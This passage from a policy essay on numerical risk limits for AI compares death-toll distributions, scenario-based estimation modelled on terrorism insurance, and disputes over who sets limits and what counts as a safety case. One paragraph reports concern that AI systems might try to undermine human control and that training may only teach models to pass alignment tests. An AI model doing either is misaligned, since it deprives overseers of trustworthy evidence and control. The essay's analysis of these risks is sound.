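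The second part can matter far more than the first. Suppose AI causes one disaster a century, with an average of 50 deaths. The table compares two assumptions about how the death toll varies. Under one, the probability of at least N deaths falls exponentially, as e^(−N/50), the simplest case Carpenter and colleagues mention. Under the other, it falls as a power law, (1 + N/50)⁻².

| | Exponential | Power law |
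|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 or more deaths | once in 270 years | once in 400 years |
| 1,000 or more deaths | once in 49 billion years | once in 44,000 years |

The frequencies for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of about a million, even though the rate of disasters and the average toll are the same. A few small AI accidents would not reveal which curve was right.

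Carpenter and colleagues consider identifying the possible events a greater obstacle than choosing a curve, which can only be done afterwards. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like, but nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI. Carpenter and colleagues base their remedy on American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios of this kind, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their frequency and cost. The teams would repeat this process to identify more of the possible disasters.

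Keeping the teams separate is sensible, because someone who has just devised a vivid disaster scenario may overestimate its probability. But the underwriters' figures would still be judgements, and those for extinction could never be corrected using insurance claims.

### The dispute over numerical limits

The main reason not to rely on numbers yet is that the estimates are unreliable. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worried that plans for outsiders to verify safety claims were premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims to verify.

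A numerical limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release, and asking different experts about each, so that no single expert controls the result. This makes deliberate manipulation harder but does not remove errors that the experts share. If the estimate for each of the five stages is too low by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

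It is also unclear who has the authority to choose the limit. Choosing one means deciding how to weigh deaths against benefits and how much future generations count, and people disagree about both. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to make them.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the lack of publicly agreed limits has weakened safety standards. In established industries, a limit is set first, and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, then shows that a particular system meets it. For instance, a protective system at the highest standard safety level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies also use the term "safety case", but for claims such as that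 a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without stating a frequency or defining catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials will mistake such claims for the kind of safety case used in established industries and approve unsafe models for military use.

They show convincingly that the terms have changed and the numbers are missing. It is harder to show that the missing numbers caused standards to fall, since commercial competition and the lack of good methods could have had the same effect. Stelling and colleagues did find that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, but these were voluntary, so the finding does not show whether a public limit would also have been weakened.

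Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the focus on extinction, which they consider speculative. Following Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, they associate an emphasis on "societal risk" with autocratic governments. But Starr's contrast was largely between counting harm in proportion to its total and giving extra weight to harm concentrated on one person. Limits on accidents with many deaths are a different matter, and elected governments adopted them in the Netherlands and Britain.

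Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave others to decide which risks to accept. By that reasoning, a company should not get to choose its own limit just because poor estimates make it doubtful whether the company has met one. California's legislature chose the figure of 50 deaths without knowing how likely such an incident was. It could choose a maximum frequency in the same way, and require developers who cannot show that they meet it to explain publicly why they should be allowed to proceed.
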